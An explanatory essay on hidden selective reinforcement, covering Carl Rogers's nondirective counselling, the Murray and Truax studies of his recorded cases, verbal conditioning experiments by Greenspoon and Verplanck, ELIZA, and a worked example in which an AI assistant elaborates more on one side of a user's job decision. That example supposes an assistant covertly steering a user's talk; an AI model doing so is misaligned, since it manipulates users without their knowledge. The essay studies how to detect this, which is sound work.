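# Hidden selective reinforcement in counsellors and AI assistants that claim only to follow

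## What is selective reinforcement, and how can a claim to follow hide it?

Selective reinforcement is responding more favourably to some kinds of statement than to others, so that the speaker makes the favoured kinds more often. A listener can do this with praise or advice, but a nod, a warmer tone or a longer reply may be enough. In the 1940s the American psychologist Carl Rogers built a method of counselling on the promise that the counsellor would follow the client and not lead. Edward Murray in the 1950s and Charles Truax in the 1960s analysed recorded sessions and reported that counsellors using this method had favoured some kinds of statement. The question of whether a listener is selectively reinforcing what it claims to follow now also arises with AI assistants, which restate and develop what their users type. Some of their developers have made written commitments about steering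 users.

Suppose a client tells a counsellor, "My mother wears me out, though I did enjoy Sunday with her," and the counsellor answers, "She wears you out." The reply is accurate, contains no opinion and uses the client's own words, but it leaves out Sunday and invites the client to continue only with the complaint. A single reply like this means little, since no listener can repeat everything. If the counsellor leaves out the pleasant part week after week, though, the client may start to mention pleasant things less often.

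### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of learning in animals. In reinforcement, the consequence of a behaviour makes that behaviour stronger or more probable, according to Oxford University Press's *Glossary* to a textbook on learning. A contingent response is a reply whose warmth, length or content depends on what kind of statement came before it. A counsellor's warmth is contingent if it is more likely after a complaint than after a happy memory. The baseline rate is how often the speaker made a given kind of statement before the listener began to favour it. Extinction is the decline of a behaviour that no longer brings its consequence. *Operant Behavior* (1953), by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, gives the example of someone who gets no answer to telephone calls and eventually stops telephoning. A counsellor who takes up only the complaints also subjects talk of happy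 memories to extinction.

Skinner insisted that the only way to identify a reinforcer is to count how often a behaviour occurs, make the event follow it, and count again. A listener's smile reinforces a person's complaints in given conditions only if it makes them more frequent, however kindly the listener meant it. Skinner thought the evidence is stronger when the behaviour comes and goes as someone alternately supplies and withholds the event, because an unrelated change is then a less likely explanation. He also noted that we can call the smile a reinforcer because complaints increased, but that it is circular to add that they increased because the smile was reinforcing.

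Skinner argued that people learn to value attention because, in general, only those who are attending to us go on to reward us in other ways, and that signs of approval become rewarding too. Attention and approval are hard to define and measure, both for scientists and for the person receiving them. A listener also doesn't have to be consistent to reinforce behaviour. Once the rewards stop, behaviour that was rewarded only now and then can persist much longer than behaviour that was rewarded the same number of times in a row.

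### Rogers's claim

In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) described a method he called nondirective counselling. The counsellor creates a warm and permissive atmosphere and shows that he understands the client's attitudes, chiefly by reflection, which means restating in his own words what the client said or felt. He does not question, probe, blame, interpret, advise, suggest, persuade or even reassure. The client decides what to explore, how often to come and when to stop. Rogers believed that clients had their own "growth forces", which would bring about change if the counsellor provided the right atmosphere and otherwise did not interfere.

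The nondirective claim depends mostly on acceptance. Rogers wrote that acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval", and that the client must be free to voice any attitude, however absurd or contradictory. The counsellor should therefore be as warm to a client who hates his father as to one who adores his. Approving of one statement would undermine this, because the client could then notice the lack of approval after the next. In terms of learning, the claim is that the counsellor's warmth is plentiful and not contingent on what the client says.

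Rogers knew how the method could go wrong. He denied that it was a way of "guiding the client while pretending to let him guide himself", but when he reviewed two early published cases, one of them from his own book, he found "vestiges of subtle directiveness" in both. Later practitioners made the claim stricter. Brodley, in *Client-Centered Therapy*, describes nondirectiveness as the absence of attitudes and behaviours that would determine the content or form of what the client expresses, or the processes that take place in the client. Because this is a claim about effects, it is much harder to live up to than a promise to withhold advice.

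Following a client without any steering may be too hard for anyone. Macmillan's *Humanistic Therapies*, a textbook section, records that Rogers conceded that one cannot be totally nondirective, and it reprints an exchange that shows the difficulty. A client who has been weeping says, rather defiantly, that he or she doesn't care. Rogers repeats the words and then adds that some part of the client must care, since some part weeps. That may well have been perceptive, but Rogers was also choosing between two things the client had just expressed, the weeping and the claim not to care.

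### How the claim conceals the pattern

A counsellor could obey all of Rogers's prohibitions and still reflect complaints more fully than pleasures, because the prohibitions cover what a counsellor might add, while selection works by leaving things out. Each reply is acceptable on its own, and the favouritism exists only across many replies. The client hears his own meaning repeated each time, so the counsellor has introduced no idea for him to object to.

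Rogers's own reasoning had this gap. In *Some Observations on the Organization of Personality* (1947), his address as retiring president of the American Psychological Association, he described "Miss Vib", a graduate student who felt muddled and without direction at her first interview. At her ninth, thirty-eight days later, she was planning for school and a job. Rogers considered whether the therapist had caused this change and rejected the idea, because nine hours seemed to him far too little to undo thirty years of patterns, and because in the recordings the therapist had never evaluated her view of herself or her behaviour.

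The conclusion may not follow even if the premise is true. A therapist who never voices a judgement may still answer sooner, or at more length, when the client sounds hopeful. Rogers reported "warm interest" throughout, but only a count could show whether that interest was equal for hopeful and despairing remarks. The evidence of change has a related weakness. Rogers based his descriptions of Miss Vib before and after therapy on what she said in the first and last interviews (outside observers had corroborated the early account of her behaviour), and a selective listener would alter what a client says. This does not mean that the therapist did alter it. Rogers's explanation may be right, but the therapist's silence about values is poor evidence for it.

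He also argued from the regularity of his cases, which tended to run from emotional release to insight and then to positive plans. The pattern was so reliable that he once found himself telling students how a case would unfold after only the first interview. He took this order as a sign of forces within the client. But a group of counsellors who consistently favoured insight and plans without noticing it would produce an orderly sequence too, so the regularity alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

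### Selection without intent

Selective reinforcement can go unnoticed without anyone intending to hide it. The plainest demonstration is a computer program that Weizenbaum (1966) describes in *ELIZA*. He built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold typed conversations, with a set of rules that made it respond roughly as a Rogerian therapist would. The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which are ranked, and drops a keyword if it finds a higher-ranking one later. When it reaches a comma or full stop, it deletes everything after that point if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it hasn't. It then turns the one remaining phrase into a reply.

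In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with his program ELIZA, the user types, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother." ELIZA prints a request to hear more about the user's family. The reply leaves out the hope of learning to get along, and the user's next remarks are about who in the family takes care of whom. ELIZA had no view on hopes or families. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for directing the talk that way. He said that whether the psychiatrist actually has one is a separate question.

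People can be nearly as unaware of their own selections. In *Empathic* (1975), Rogers recalled that when he and his students replayed their early recordings, they could pick out the one remark that had turned a client's dull talk into self-exploration, or had made a fruitful passage go shallow. He also reported that therapists' ratings of their own empathy agreed poorly with the ratings of clients and of unbiased judges who heard the recordings, while clients and judges agreed fairly well with each other. This evidence is indirect, because empathy differs from even-handedness, but it suggests that a counsellor's sincere assurance that he favours nothing should not count for much.

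Present-day AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that have learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a conversation. Their developers then train them further to be useful, partly through preference training, in which people or automated systems rate competing replies and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the better-rated ones more likely. Weizenbaum could look up a keyword's rank in ELIZA's script, but nobody writes down which remarks a modern assistant should answer more fully. If an assistant tends to answer some remarks more fully than others, its developer may learn of it only by testing.

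### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about steering often confuse three questions: whether the listener responds differently to different statements, whether the speaker changes as a result, and whether either of them knows. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a counsellor may show more interest whenever a client mentions dreams, yet the client may keep talking about the rent. A client may also change a great deal with a listener who treats every remark alike.

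From the 1950s, psychologists ran verbal conditioning experiments, in which a listener gave a small signal, such as a murmured "hm-hm", after one kind of utterance to see whether it became more frequent. According to *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, people at once used the results to argue that Rogerian therapy was directive too. But these experiments can show at most that speakers are open to this sort of influence. Finding out whether any counsellor murmured selectively requires recordings of counsellors.

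The opposite mistake is to infer reinforcement from the listener's responses alone. *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* compares two therapists by transition probability, the chance that one kind of message is followed by another given kind. After a client mentioned an improvement, the solution-focused therapist stayed on the subject of improvements 47 per cent of the time and the cognitive-behavioural therapist 35 per cent. The solution-focused therapist went on with the problem instead 3 per cent of the time and the cognitive-behavioural therapist 16 per cent. The figures don't show whether either client then spoke of improvements more often.

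Awareness here means that the speaker can report which statements the listener was favouring. Skinner held that reinforcement does not require awareness, since people may be unable to describe a contingency that has clearly affected them. Asking a speaker "Did you feel steered?" therefore tests awareness but does not answer the other two questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a user talks to an assistant about whether to leave a job. Of the user's first hundred relevant statements, 50 favour leaving and 50 favour staying. The assistant answers some with an elaboration, a reply that develops an idea beyond what the speaker said, and only acknowledges the rest. It elaborates on 40 of the statements for leaving, a rate of 40/50 = 0.8, and 20 of those for staying, a rate of 20/50 = 0.4. Of the user's next hundred relevant statements, 70 favour leaving.

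The gap between 0.8 and 0.4 is good evidence of a contingent response, because chance would almost never produce a gap that wide if the statements were independent of one another. The cause is still unclear. Perhaps the user put the case for leaving in longer sentences, or as questions, and the assistant would have elaborated anything phrased that way. The gap also isn't evidence that the elaborations affected the user, who may have skimmed them all.

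The rise from 50 to 70 per cent shows that the user's talk changed, but this could have happened in many ways without the assistant's influence. The user may have received a better offer, or may have leaned towards leaving all along and revealed it gradually over a hundred statements. Even the two numbers together don't prove that the assistant caused the change. A user who is already coming to favour leaving may argue for it in more detail, which gives the assistant more to develop, and would have said more for leaving anyway.

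Raw counts also mislead when the user's statements are unevenly split. If 70 favour leaving and 30 favour staying, an assistant that elaborates 60 per cent of each will develop 42 points for leaving and 18 for staying, even though it has favoured neither side. The comparison therefore has to use rates. If the assistant keeps to its old rates of 0.8 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, it will develop 56 points for leaving and 12 for staying. The share of its elaborations that concern leaving rises from two thirds to more than four fifths, although its way of responding has not changed. Every elaboration still begins from something the user said, so a user who checked the replies one by one would find that the assistant had followed in each.

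To show reinforcement, somebody would have to run Skinner's test. They would measure the baseline rate while the assistant treats both sides alike, then have it favour leaving in some conversations and staying in others, chosen at random, and see whether the users' statements move in opposite directions. The difference should shrink when the assistant goes back to treating both sides alike. The comparison conversations should contain as much elaboration as the others, 30 statements on each side in this example, because otherwise the amount of engagement might explain the result. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes behaviour analysts' standard version of this precaution, which is to deliver the reinforcer regardless of what the subject does.

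Equal treatment is a fair baseline for comparison, but it can still influence people. Skinner gave pigeons food every fifteen seconds regardless of what they were doing, and they began hopping, strutting and turning in circles because food had happened to arrive during similar movements. An assistant that elaborated equally on both sides of the job question might still reinforce something in its user, even if only the habit of bringing such decisions to an assistant.

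## What did the recordings of counselling sessions show?

Rogers supplied much of the evidence that other psychologists later used against his method. He was the first therapist to record sessions with clients and offer them for study, according to the Online Archive of California's *Rogers (Carl R.) Collection, 1902-2022, bulk 1955-1989*, a guide to his papers. Anyone with a recording could count how a counsellor responded to each kind of statement instead of relying on the counsellor's own account.

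Nobody told Rogers which remarks to favour, so the recordings weren't experiments. The analysts could only check whether he responded differently to different kinds of statement and whether the kinds he favoured became more frequent as therapy went on.

### Truax's study of one long case

Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers on research at the University of Wisconsin, published *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* in 1966. He chose a single long, successful case that Rogers had treated. He took short excerpts from the tapes, each containing a statement by Rogers, the client's response and Rogers's reply, so raters could compare what the client said with how Rogers answered.

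The raters scored Rogers on empathy (how well he grasped what the client was feeling), warmth (acceptance and care without conditions) and directiveness. Truax treated empathy and warmth as likely rewards and directiveness as a likely deterrent. If Rogers's account of his method was right, none of these should have depended on what the client had just said.

Raters also scored the client on nine classes of behaviour. Rogers responded differently to high and low levels of five of them.

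| Class of client behaviour | Did Rogers respond selectively? |
|---|---|
| Learning to make distinctions about oneself and one's feelings | Yes |
| Ambiguity (Rogers favoured clear statements) | Yes |
| Insight | Yes |
| Similarity to Rogers's own style of expression | Yes |
| Focus on one's problems | Yes |
| Catharsis, the release of pent-up feeling | No |
| Blocking, or getting stuck | No |
| Anxiety | No |
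| Negative as against positive feeling | No |

Rogers tended to be more empathic, warmer and less directive when the client spoke in a style similar to his own. Of the results, this is the hardest to reconcile with a promise to follow the client.

Truax predicted that if these responses were acting as reinforcement, the five favoured classes would become more frequent during therapy and the other four would not. The prediction held for seven of the nine classes. Four of the five favoured classes became more frequent (counting clarity as the favoured end of the ambiguity scale), and three of the other four showed no reliable change.

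That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five of the nine classes changed, and 21 of the 126 possible sets of five include at least four of Rogers's five favourites. A match at least this good would therefore turn up one time in six even if the changes had nothing to do with what Rogers favoured. There are also fewer than nine independent tests because the classes overlap. For example, someone who gains insight will usually be making finer distinctions about his feelings too.

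The evidence that Rogers responded selectively is stronger. Three qualities and nine classes give 27 correlations, and one or two of these would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Rogers's responses varied reliably with five of the nine classes, which is hard to explain by chance, although the scales overlap, so chance results would tend to occur together.

As the "No" rows in the table show, Truax found no sign that Rogers responded differently to negative and positive feelings, in keeping with his principle of acceptance, or that he favoured calm over anxiety. Rogers mostly favoured a way of working in which the client spoke clearly, stayed with the problem and came to understand it. The study doesn't support the common suspicion that he rewarded cheerful talk, though a small set of excerpts could easily miss a modest bias about feelings.

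Some of the selectivity may have arisen because clear remarks are easier to understand than muddled ones, especially if the speaker talks as you do. Rogers's empathy could therefore have varied even if he was trying equally hard throughout. This explains less of the variation in his warmth. It also doesn't rule out reinforcement, since a client who feels better understood after speaking clearly has still been rewarded for clarity.

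The ratings may also be biased. To judge whether a reply is empathic, a rater has to know what the client said, so the client's words affect the scores for both people. A rater who admires a client's insightful remark may also score Rogers's reply to it generously. Using separate raters for Rogers and the client would only reduce this problem, because those scoring empathy would still need to hear the client.

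The choice of case is also a problem. It was chosen for its success, and insight, clarity and attention to one's problems are close to what people mean when they say that therapy is going well. These would probably have increased whoever the therapist was and whatever made the therapy succeed. The case was also long. Kamerschen, who studied recorded therapy at Michigan State University, found that the longer a therapy lasted, the more successful the therapist tended to rate it. A long and successful case is thus likely to be one in which client and therapist suited each other, and it may be a poor guide to how Rogers responded to clients he found difficult.

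A failed case treated by Rogers would have made a useful comparison. If he had favoured insight just as strongly there and the client had gained none, it would be harder to believe that his favour produced insight. Studying a group of therapists with different preferences would be better still, because it could show whether each therapist's clients moved towards what that therapist favoured.

### Murray and the case of Herbert Bryan

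Ten years before Truax, Edward Murray had analysed an earlier case of Rogers's, involving a client called Herbert Bryan. Rogers had printed all eight interviews in his 1942 book *Counseling and Psychotherapy*. He later admitted to finding traces of subtle directiveness in a case from his own book, apparently this one, so Murray was studying the method at a stage that Rogers himself thought imperfect.

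Murray sorted the client's statements by content and classed Rogers's responses as mildly approving or mildly disapproving. According to Karl's 1967 dissertation on recorded therapy, *Completed Psychotherapies*, Murray's categories included expressions of independence and intellectual defences. Statements in the categories Rogers tended to approve became more frequent over the course of therapy, while those in the categories he tended to disapprove became less frequent. Murray also reported that the approvals grew stronger and more frequent as the sessions went on.

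The best-known figure from the study is a correlation of 0.97 between the number of approvals in an hour and the percentage of the client's statements that fell in the approved categories. Murray found the same correlation for disapproval. The figure shows much less than it seems to, though it is extraordinarily high for research on conversation.

Suppose Rogers approved half of the client's remarks about independence in every session. In an hour with 10 such remarks he would give 5 approvals, and in an equally long hour with 40 he would give 20. The correlation would be perfect, even if the client had become more independent because of a new job. Rogers could only approve remarks the client made, so the two counts would rise together whatever caused the increase. The sample was also tiny. Murray reported the correlation for disapproval as significant at the 5 per cent level and the one for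 approval at the 1 per cent level. A correlation as high as 0.97 can pass the 5 per cent test but fail the 1 per cent test only if it rests on about four sessions.

Caracena (1963) raised another objection in *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy*, a dissertation at the same university, by distinguishing between eliciting a statement and reinforcing it. A listener who says "Tell me more about that" will usually elicit more about it, because people learn to answer such requests long before they enter therapy. The listener's responses reinforce such statements only if they make the speaker more likely to produce them later than he was at the start.

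A made-up example shows why the difference matters for Murray's result. Suppose a client always has a 70 per cent chance of continuing with a subject when the therapist encourages it and a 30 per cent chance when the therapist discourages it. If the therapist encourages the subject 40 per cent of the time in the early sessions and 90 per cent of the time by the end, the client will go from continuing with it 46 per cent of the time to 66 per cent, without having learned anything. Murray himself reported that Rogers's approvals increased, so Caracena concluded that the study was evidence that approval elicits statements, not that it reinforces them.

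This limits what Murray showed, but it does little to support the claim that the counselling was nondirective. A counsellor who increasingly elicits one kind of talk is steering the session, even if the effect would end when he stopped. Caracena agreed, and wrote that even Rogers's nondirective method was directive in that mild approval and disapproval swayed his clients.

### Approaching and avoiding hostility and dependency

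Studies of single cases couldn't show whether any of this was peculiar to Rogers. In 1960 Albert Bandura, Lipsher and Miller published an analysis of how therapists responded when patients expressed hostility in early therapy interviews. A 1962 study by Winder and colleagues included dependency, roughly the wish for someone else to help, guide or look after you. The patients in both studies were mostly parents whose children were attending the same clinic. Their therapists were not necessarily followers of Rogers, so the results are better evidence about therapy conversations in general than about whether nondirective counsellors kept their promise.

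Both teams classed each of the therapist's responses as approach or avoidance. Approach responses were designed to draw out more talk on the subject, and avoidance responses to inhibit, discourage or divert it. For example, if a patient says, "I can't decide anything without my sister," a therapist who asks what happens when she isn't there is approaching dependency, while one who asks about the patient's job is avoiding it.

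Patients usually continued with hostile talk when the therapist approached it and dropped it more often when the therapist avoided it. Winder's team found the same pattern for talk about dependency in the first two recorded sessions of 23 patients. Caracena found it again among university students, who were younger and had more often come voluntarily. Kopplin's *Eliciting Responses in Client-Therapist Interaction* extended the work to affiliation, self-assertion, sex and vague emotion.

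Two of Kopplin's results suggest that therapists influenced what clients discussed, rather than simply approaching subjects that clients were already eager to talk about. Clients were no more likely to continue after an approach response if their previous statement had been emotional. They also tended to go along with subjects that the therapist had introduced. According to Karl, Kopplin also found that the therapist's response influenced what came next more than the client's own preceding statement did.

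A recent and much larger analysis, *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (2026), supports the general point. Across 1,573 sessions, when therapists showed more empathy or explored more, clients disclosed more in their next turn. The association was consistent but small.

What a therapist takes up probably affects the client's next remark. This result is a little less surprising given how the coders defined approach. They gave a response that label if it seemed designed to get the client to continue, so the studies show, in effect, that clients tend to continue when therapists invite them to. A warmer tone on one subject than on another is a much subtler signal, and the coders did not score it. Caracena noticed while listening to the tapes that one therapist's exploring questions sounded curious and another's had a hostile edge,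 yet both counted as approach.

### Did the effect last?

Caracena tested whether approaching dependency did more than elicit the next remark. He collected 72 recordings of first and second interviews with 60 clients at the university's counselling centre. The 30 therapists were six experienced staff members, twelve interns and twelve students handling some of their first cases. He divided each interview into an earlier and a later part and compared clients whose therapists usually approached dependency with those whose therapists did so less often.

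He proposed two signs of learning. As the hour went on, clients might become more likely to continue talking about dependency after an approach response. They might also bring it up on their own more often, which would be stronger evidence because no response from the therapist would have immediately prompted it. Among clients whose therapists mainly approached dependency, both measures rose as expected, but neither rise was statistically significant.

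The test was fair but not decisive. An hour is a short time for a habit to form, especially if clients arrive already used to taking up whatever a professional asks about. The therapists approached dependency so often that there was too little avoidance to measure its effect properly. Judges also scored how often therapists approached each of eight kinds of dependent statement, but their agreement was satisfactory for only two kinds. Reinforcement may have occurred over the hour but been too weak for these measures to detect. Still, Caracena's result means that the well-established effect on the next remark can't be treated as evidence of lasting change.

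Another possible lasting effect is on whether the client comes back. Winder and colleagues had reported that patients tended to stay in therapy if their therapists approached dependency and to leave early if their therapists avoided it. This suggested that talk in the session could alter behaviour outside it. But three of the therapists had only patients who left, so something else about those therapists could have explained the result. Caracena tried to address this by drawing clients who stayed and clients who left from the same therapists as far as possible, and the link disappeared. The more likable clients were the most likely to stay.

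Staff therapists approached dependency more than interns or students did. Kamerschen similarly found that inexperienced therapists were less likely to approach hostility and dependency than the two more experienced groups combined. Caracena had expected this, on the theory that therapists learn to approach dependency because it keeps clients in therapy. But he found no such benefit in his own data, so it is unclear what would have taught them to do it. Perhaps experienced therapists are less nervous about these subjects.

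Other work that Karl reviews gives some support to that guess. Barnes reported in 1963 that therapists who had personal conflicts about hostility, dependency or sex avoided those subjects more with their clients, and increasingly so as therapy went on. Cutler found in 1958 that therapists misreported how often their clients showed behaviour that troubled the therapists themselves. If both findings hold, a therapist will be most selective in the areas where his own account of the session is least reliable.

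Karl's own study followed whole courses of therapy. He took ten-minute segments at random from 330 recorded interviews with 25 women at a university counselling centre. Hostile talk declined significantly from the first sessions to the middle and last ones. He had predicted that the therapists of clients who came to terms with their aggressive feelings would approach hostility more than other therapists did, but he found no reliable difference.

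The decline is a reason for caution about Truax and Murray. What people talk about in therapy changes over time, and hostility may fall because clients have aired their grievances or because their lives have improved. Attributing a rise or fall across sessions to the therapist therefore requires a comparison group. Karl also found that some kinds of content were more common in certain parts of the hour, so a set of excerpts that takes more from the ends of later sessions than from the ends of earlier ones could show a change that never took place. Several of his findings contradicted those of other researchers, and he argued against generalising from a single sample to larger populations, a caution that applies at least as much to a sample of one client.

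### The client also shapes the therapist

Clients can also reinforce a counsellor, Rogers included, by showing interest, gratitude or relief. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* recalls a cartoon in which one laboratory rat boasts to another that it has trained the researcher to give it food whenever it presses the lever.

In both of the Rogers cases, the client may also have been influencing Rogers. Murray took the growing number of approvals as part of Rogers's influence on Herbert Bryan, but Rogers may have approved more often because Bryan became easier to approve of. In the case Truax studied, a client who grew clearer and more insightful would have given Rogers more chances to show accurate empathy. If that encouraged the client in turn, each was reinforcing the other, and it makes little sense to ask which one started it. Caracena's small set of paired interviews gives a hint of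 the same influence of clients on therapists. He compared eleven scores for the twelve clients whose first and second interviews he had, and only the therapists' overall rate of approach rose, so the therapists had changed more than the clients.

*Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* also examines the filmed session that Rogers held in the 1960s with a client known as Gloria, relating each person's behaviour at one moment to what came 30 seconds before. As one of them became more dominant, the other became more submissive. This fits Rogers giving way when Gloria took charge, as his method required, but it fits equally well with Gloria giving way when Rogers took charge, so this single session doesn't show who was following.

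If Rogers's warmth changed because the client had trained him, it still depended on what the client said, so mutual influence doesn't support the strict nondirective claim. Mutual influence does weaken the picture many readers took from Truax and Murray, of a therapist covertly moulding a passive client. It also means that answering the causal question requires studies that control the listener's responses, as the verbal conditioning experiments did.

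### Is nondirectiveness an attitude?

Whatever the quality of the statistics, client-centred therapists argue that nondirectiveness is an attitude towards the client, which counting responses doesn't measure. On their view, a counsellor who sincerely accepts whatever the client brings, and has no plan for where the client should go, is nondirective even if some of his replies are warmer than others. His replies would vary anyway, because he is responding to a particular person.

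The argument has some force against Murray, because what he coded as approval needn't have been approval in Rogers's sense. Caracena observed that Murray's approving responses resembled Caracena's own approach category, and a therapist can invite someone to say more about hating his father without approving of the hatred. The argument also works against part of Truax's result. Unconditional regard is regard for the person, and a therapist can care about someone steadily while understanding some of his remarks better than others, so empathy can vary while acceptance stays constant.

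In 1957, Rogers listed the conditions he considered necessary and sufficient for therapy to work. He required the therapist to be genuine, empathic and unconditionally accepting, and the client to perceive these attitudes. A client can perceive them only through what the therapist says and does. If the warmth a therapist shows varies with the client's style of speech, the client perceives conditional acceptance, whatever the therapist feels.

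*The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* makes a similar objection. Rogers began by explaining what a therapist should do and gradually moved to what a therapist should be, but researchers in his tradition still assumed that outside judges could rate the core conditions from recordings. Truax worked within that tradition and used qualities that Rogers considered essential. If ratings of recorded empathy and warmth can count as evidence that the method helps people, the same kind of ratings can also show that a therapist was selective.

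Brodley, another defender of the method, argues that the differences between strictly client-centred therapy and related but less strict therapies probably show up on tapes and films, and probably affect clients' lives. This position is stronger than treating the attitude as private, because it allows recordings to disprove a particular therapist's claim to be nondirective. A follower of Brodley could answer Truax by saying that Rogers fell short of the standard in this case, as he admitted doing in earlier ones. That reply is reasonable, but it makes nondirectiveness an ideal that the method's founder didn't reliably meet, and it gives clients little reason to assume that an ordinary counsellor will do better.

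Critics sometimes overstated their case. Bandura and Walters doubted in 1963 that therapists who professed unconditional acceptance achieved it, since these therapists expressed approval and disapproval in many subtle ways. Karl pointed out that therapists who worked from learning theory could be just as guilty of giving such signals inadvertently. Selectivity seems to be common to therapists of all schools, but the Rogerians differed in having said they didn't do it.

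The school eventually put less weight on that claim. Lietaer's *La evolucion historica del paradigma de Carl Rogers* describes the school's main development as a move from a nondirective approach towards one oriented to the client's experience. A therapist who says openly that he will pay special attention to what the client is feeling has chosen which remarks to take up, and the client can object to that choice. Rogers's preference for clear, insightful talk about problems might have been unobjectionable if he had told his clients about it, since most would presumably have agreed.

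## Do a listener's small signals change what people say, and do people notice?

The recordings of Rogers could not show whether his warmth changed his clients, because Rogers alone decided when to be warm. In a verbal conditioning experiment, the researcher decides which statements the listener will favour and measures whether they become more frequent.

Psychologists had been running these experiments for more than a decade when Truax published his analysis in 1966. Most of the experiments produced the expected increase, although Thompson (1973), in *Shaping Appropriate Verbal Responses in a Social Situation*, notes that a 1958 review by Leonard Krasner found no increase in about a quarter of the studies. Psychologists found it harder to agree on what the increases meant. Approval might strengthen a way of talking automatically, as food strengthens lever-pressing in a rat, or people might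 work out what the listener wants and decide to supply it.

### Greenspoon's plural nouns

In 1955 Joel Greenspoon published the experiment that most of the others copied. He asked people to say single words in any order, and he murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. Dixon (1966) recounts in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* that these people said significantly more plural nouns than a control group that did the same task without the murmur.

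Greenspoon needed a control group because the kinds of words people list can change without reinforcement. Someone who begins with the objects in the room may later turn to animals or vegetables and say more plurals for that reason alone, but this should happen about equally often in both groups. Plural nouns suited his purpose because few people care how many they say, and because they are common enough to reinforce but rare enough to leave room for an increase. He had less success with words other than plural nouns, and suggested that people already said so many of these that the number could hardly rise.

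He interviewed each person briefly afterwards and excluded from his analysis anyone who had connected the murmur with plural nouns. Fewer than 15 per cent had, according to Thompson. The experiment therefore seemed to show that a listener could change people's speech without their knowing what he was favouring, as Skinner's account predicted. This was uncomfortable for counsellors, who often murmur "mmm-hmm" as they listen.

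Wilson and Verplanck (1956), in *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, had Harvard students try the procedure on fellow students. Plural nouns became more frequent in 13 of 14 speakers, with a median increase of 95 per cent. Half of the student experimenters made no sound and just wrote the word down with an obvious hand movement, which worked on six of their seven speakers.

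In a second experiment, the students favoured words related to either travel or living things. Of the 16 speakers, 14 used the favoured kind more often, while use of the other kind did not change significantly, so the signals probably did not just liven people up. This experiment is closer to what a counsellor might do, because it concerns what people talk about rather than their grammar.

Wilson and Verplanck concluded that Greenspoon's effect was easy to reproduce, but Krasner's review showed that other researchers had less success. Differences between experimenters probably explain some of this variation. Frederick Kanfer found that these differences were among the largest in his data, even though he had taken precautions to limit the experimenters' contact with the speakers.

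### Agreeing with everything a friend says

Saying disconnected words to an experimenter isn't much like talking to a counsellor. Verplanck, in *The Control of the Content of Conversation* (1955), tried the method in ordinary conversations. Seventeen students from a course on learning talked to 24 people who did not know they were in an experiment. Most of these people were the students' friends or roommates, but they also included an uncle, a date and a stranger. They talked mainly in student rooms, on topics including Marxism, architecture, holidays and the pianist Liberace.

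Each conversation lasted at least half an hour, which the student divided into three ten-minute periods. In the first period, the student mostly listened and recorded the baseline rate of opinions with small marks that looked like doodles. Students counted a statement as an opinion only if it began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe". In the second period, they responded to every opinion. Some agreed, by saying something like "You're right" or nodding and smiling, and others paraphrased the opinion. In the third period, they either disagreed with each opinion or stopped responding to anything the speaker said. The students contributed no ideas of their own.

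Seventeen speakers went through the periods in that order, nine with agreement and eight with paraphrase. With the other seven speakers, the student agreed with every opinion in the first and third periods and was unresponsive in the second. The table gives the median share of statements that were opinions.

| Period | Main groups (17 speakers) | Comparison group (7 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | Baseline: 0.320 | Agreement: 0.574 |
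| Second ten minutes | Agreement or paraphrase: 0.558 | No response: 0.302 |
| Third ten minutes | Disagreement or no response: 0.333 | Agreement: 0.603 |

All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions under reinforcement than in the period just before it, which for the comparison group was the silent middle period. If each speaker's share had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 24 rising would have been about one in 17 million. The share fell for 21 of them when the reinforcement stopped. The speakers did not talk noticeably more; the median rate in the main groups stayed between 5.2 and 5.7 statements a minute. A speaker at the median throughout would have given about 17 opinions in the first ten minutes, 32 in the second and 17 in the third.

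The seven speakers in the comparison group gave the fewest opinions in the middle of the conversation, so the result is unlikely to be explained simply by people becoming more opinionated as they warm up and then tiring. Taken at face value, the experiment comes close to the test Skinner recommended, in which a behaviour comes and goes as someone supplies and withholds the reinforcing event.

The result for paraphrase matters most for Rogers's method, because reflection is a form of paraphrase. Among speakers whose opinions the students paraphrased, the median speaker's share of opinions roughly doubled. Among those who received agreement, it rose by about three quarters. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so paraphrase worked at least about as well, but its effect varied far more. The share of opinions barely moved in one speaker and rose more than elevenfold in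 another, which is possible only for someone who starts with hardly any opinions. With agreement, every speaker's share in the main groups rose to between one and a half and nearly six times its starting level. Verplanck had not told the students how to paraphrase, and thought they had probably used many different kinds of paraphrase.

So a counsellor who only restates what a client has said may be reinforcing it as much as one who says "I agree". But the experiment doesn't show that paraphrase can move people towards a particular opinion, because the students reinforced every opinion and the speakers gave more opinions of every sort. A speaker who hated Liberace at the start may well have said so more often without changing their mind.

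Caracena's distinction between eliciting a statement and reinforcing it also applies. A person who has just heard "That's so" may add another thought on the subject. People would then state more opinions while the listener agreed and fewer afterwards, as they did, even if they had learned nothing. Reinforced habits also fade when the reward stops, so the rise and fall fits either explanation.

None of the speakers showed any sign of knowing that they were in an experiment. This is weaker evidence that they were unaware than it appears, because the students were told to abandon the experiment if the speaker seemed suspicious. The students also relied on what speakers happened to say and did not interview them afterwards. Some speakers became angry in the third period or complained that the student had lost interest, so they had noticed a change in the listener, but it is less clear whether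 any of them connected it with their opinions.

Verplanck says in a footnote that he once described the experiment to someone in casual conversation, and that person then carried it out on him. He gave more opinions and didn't notice. This suggests that knowing about this kind of influence may offer little protection against it, but it is a single case that nobody recorded.

### Could anyone trust the students' counts?

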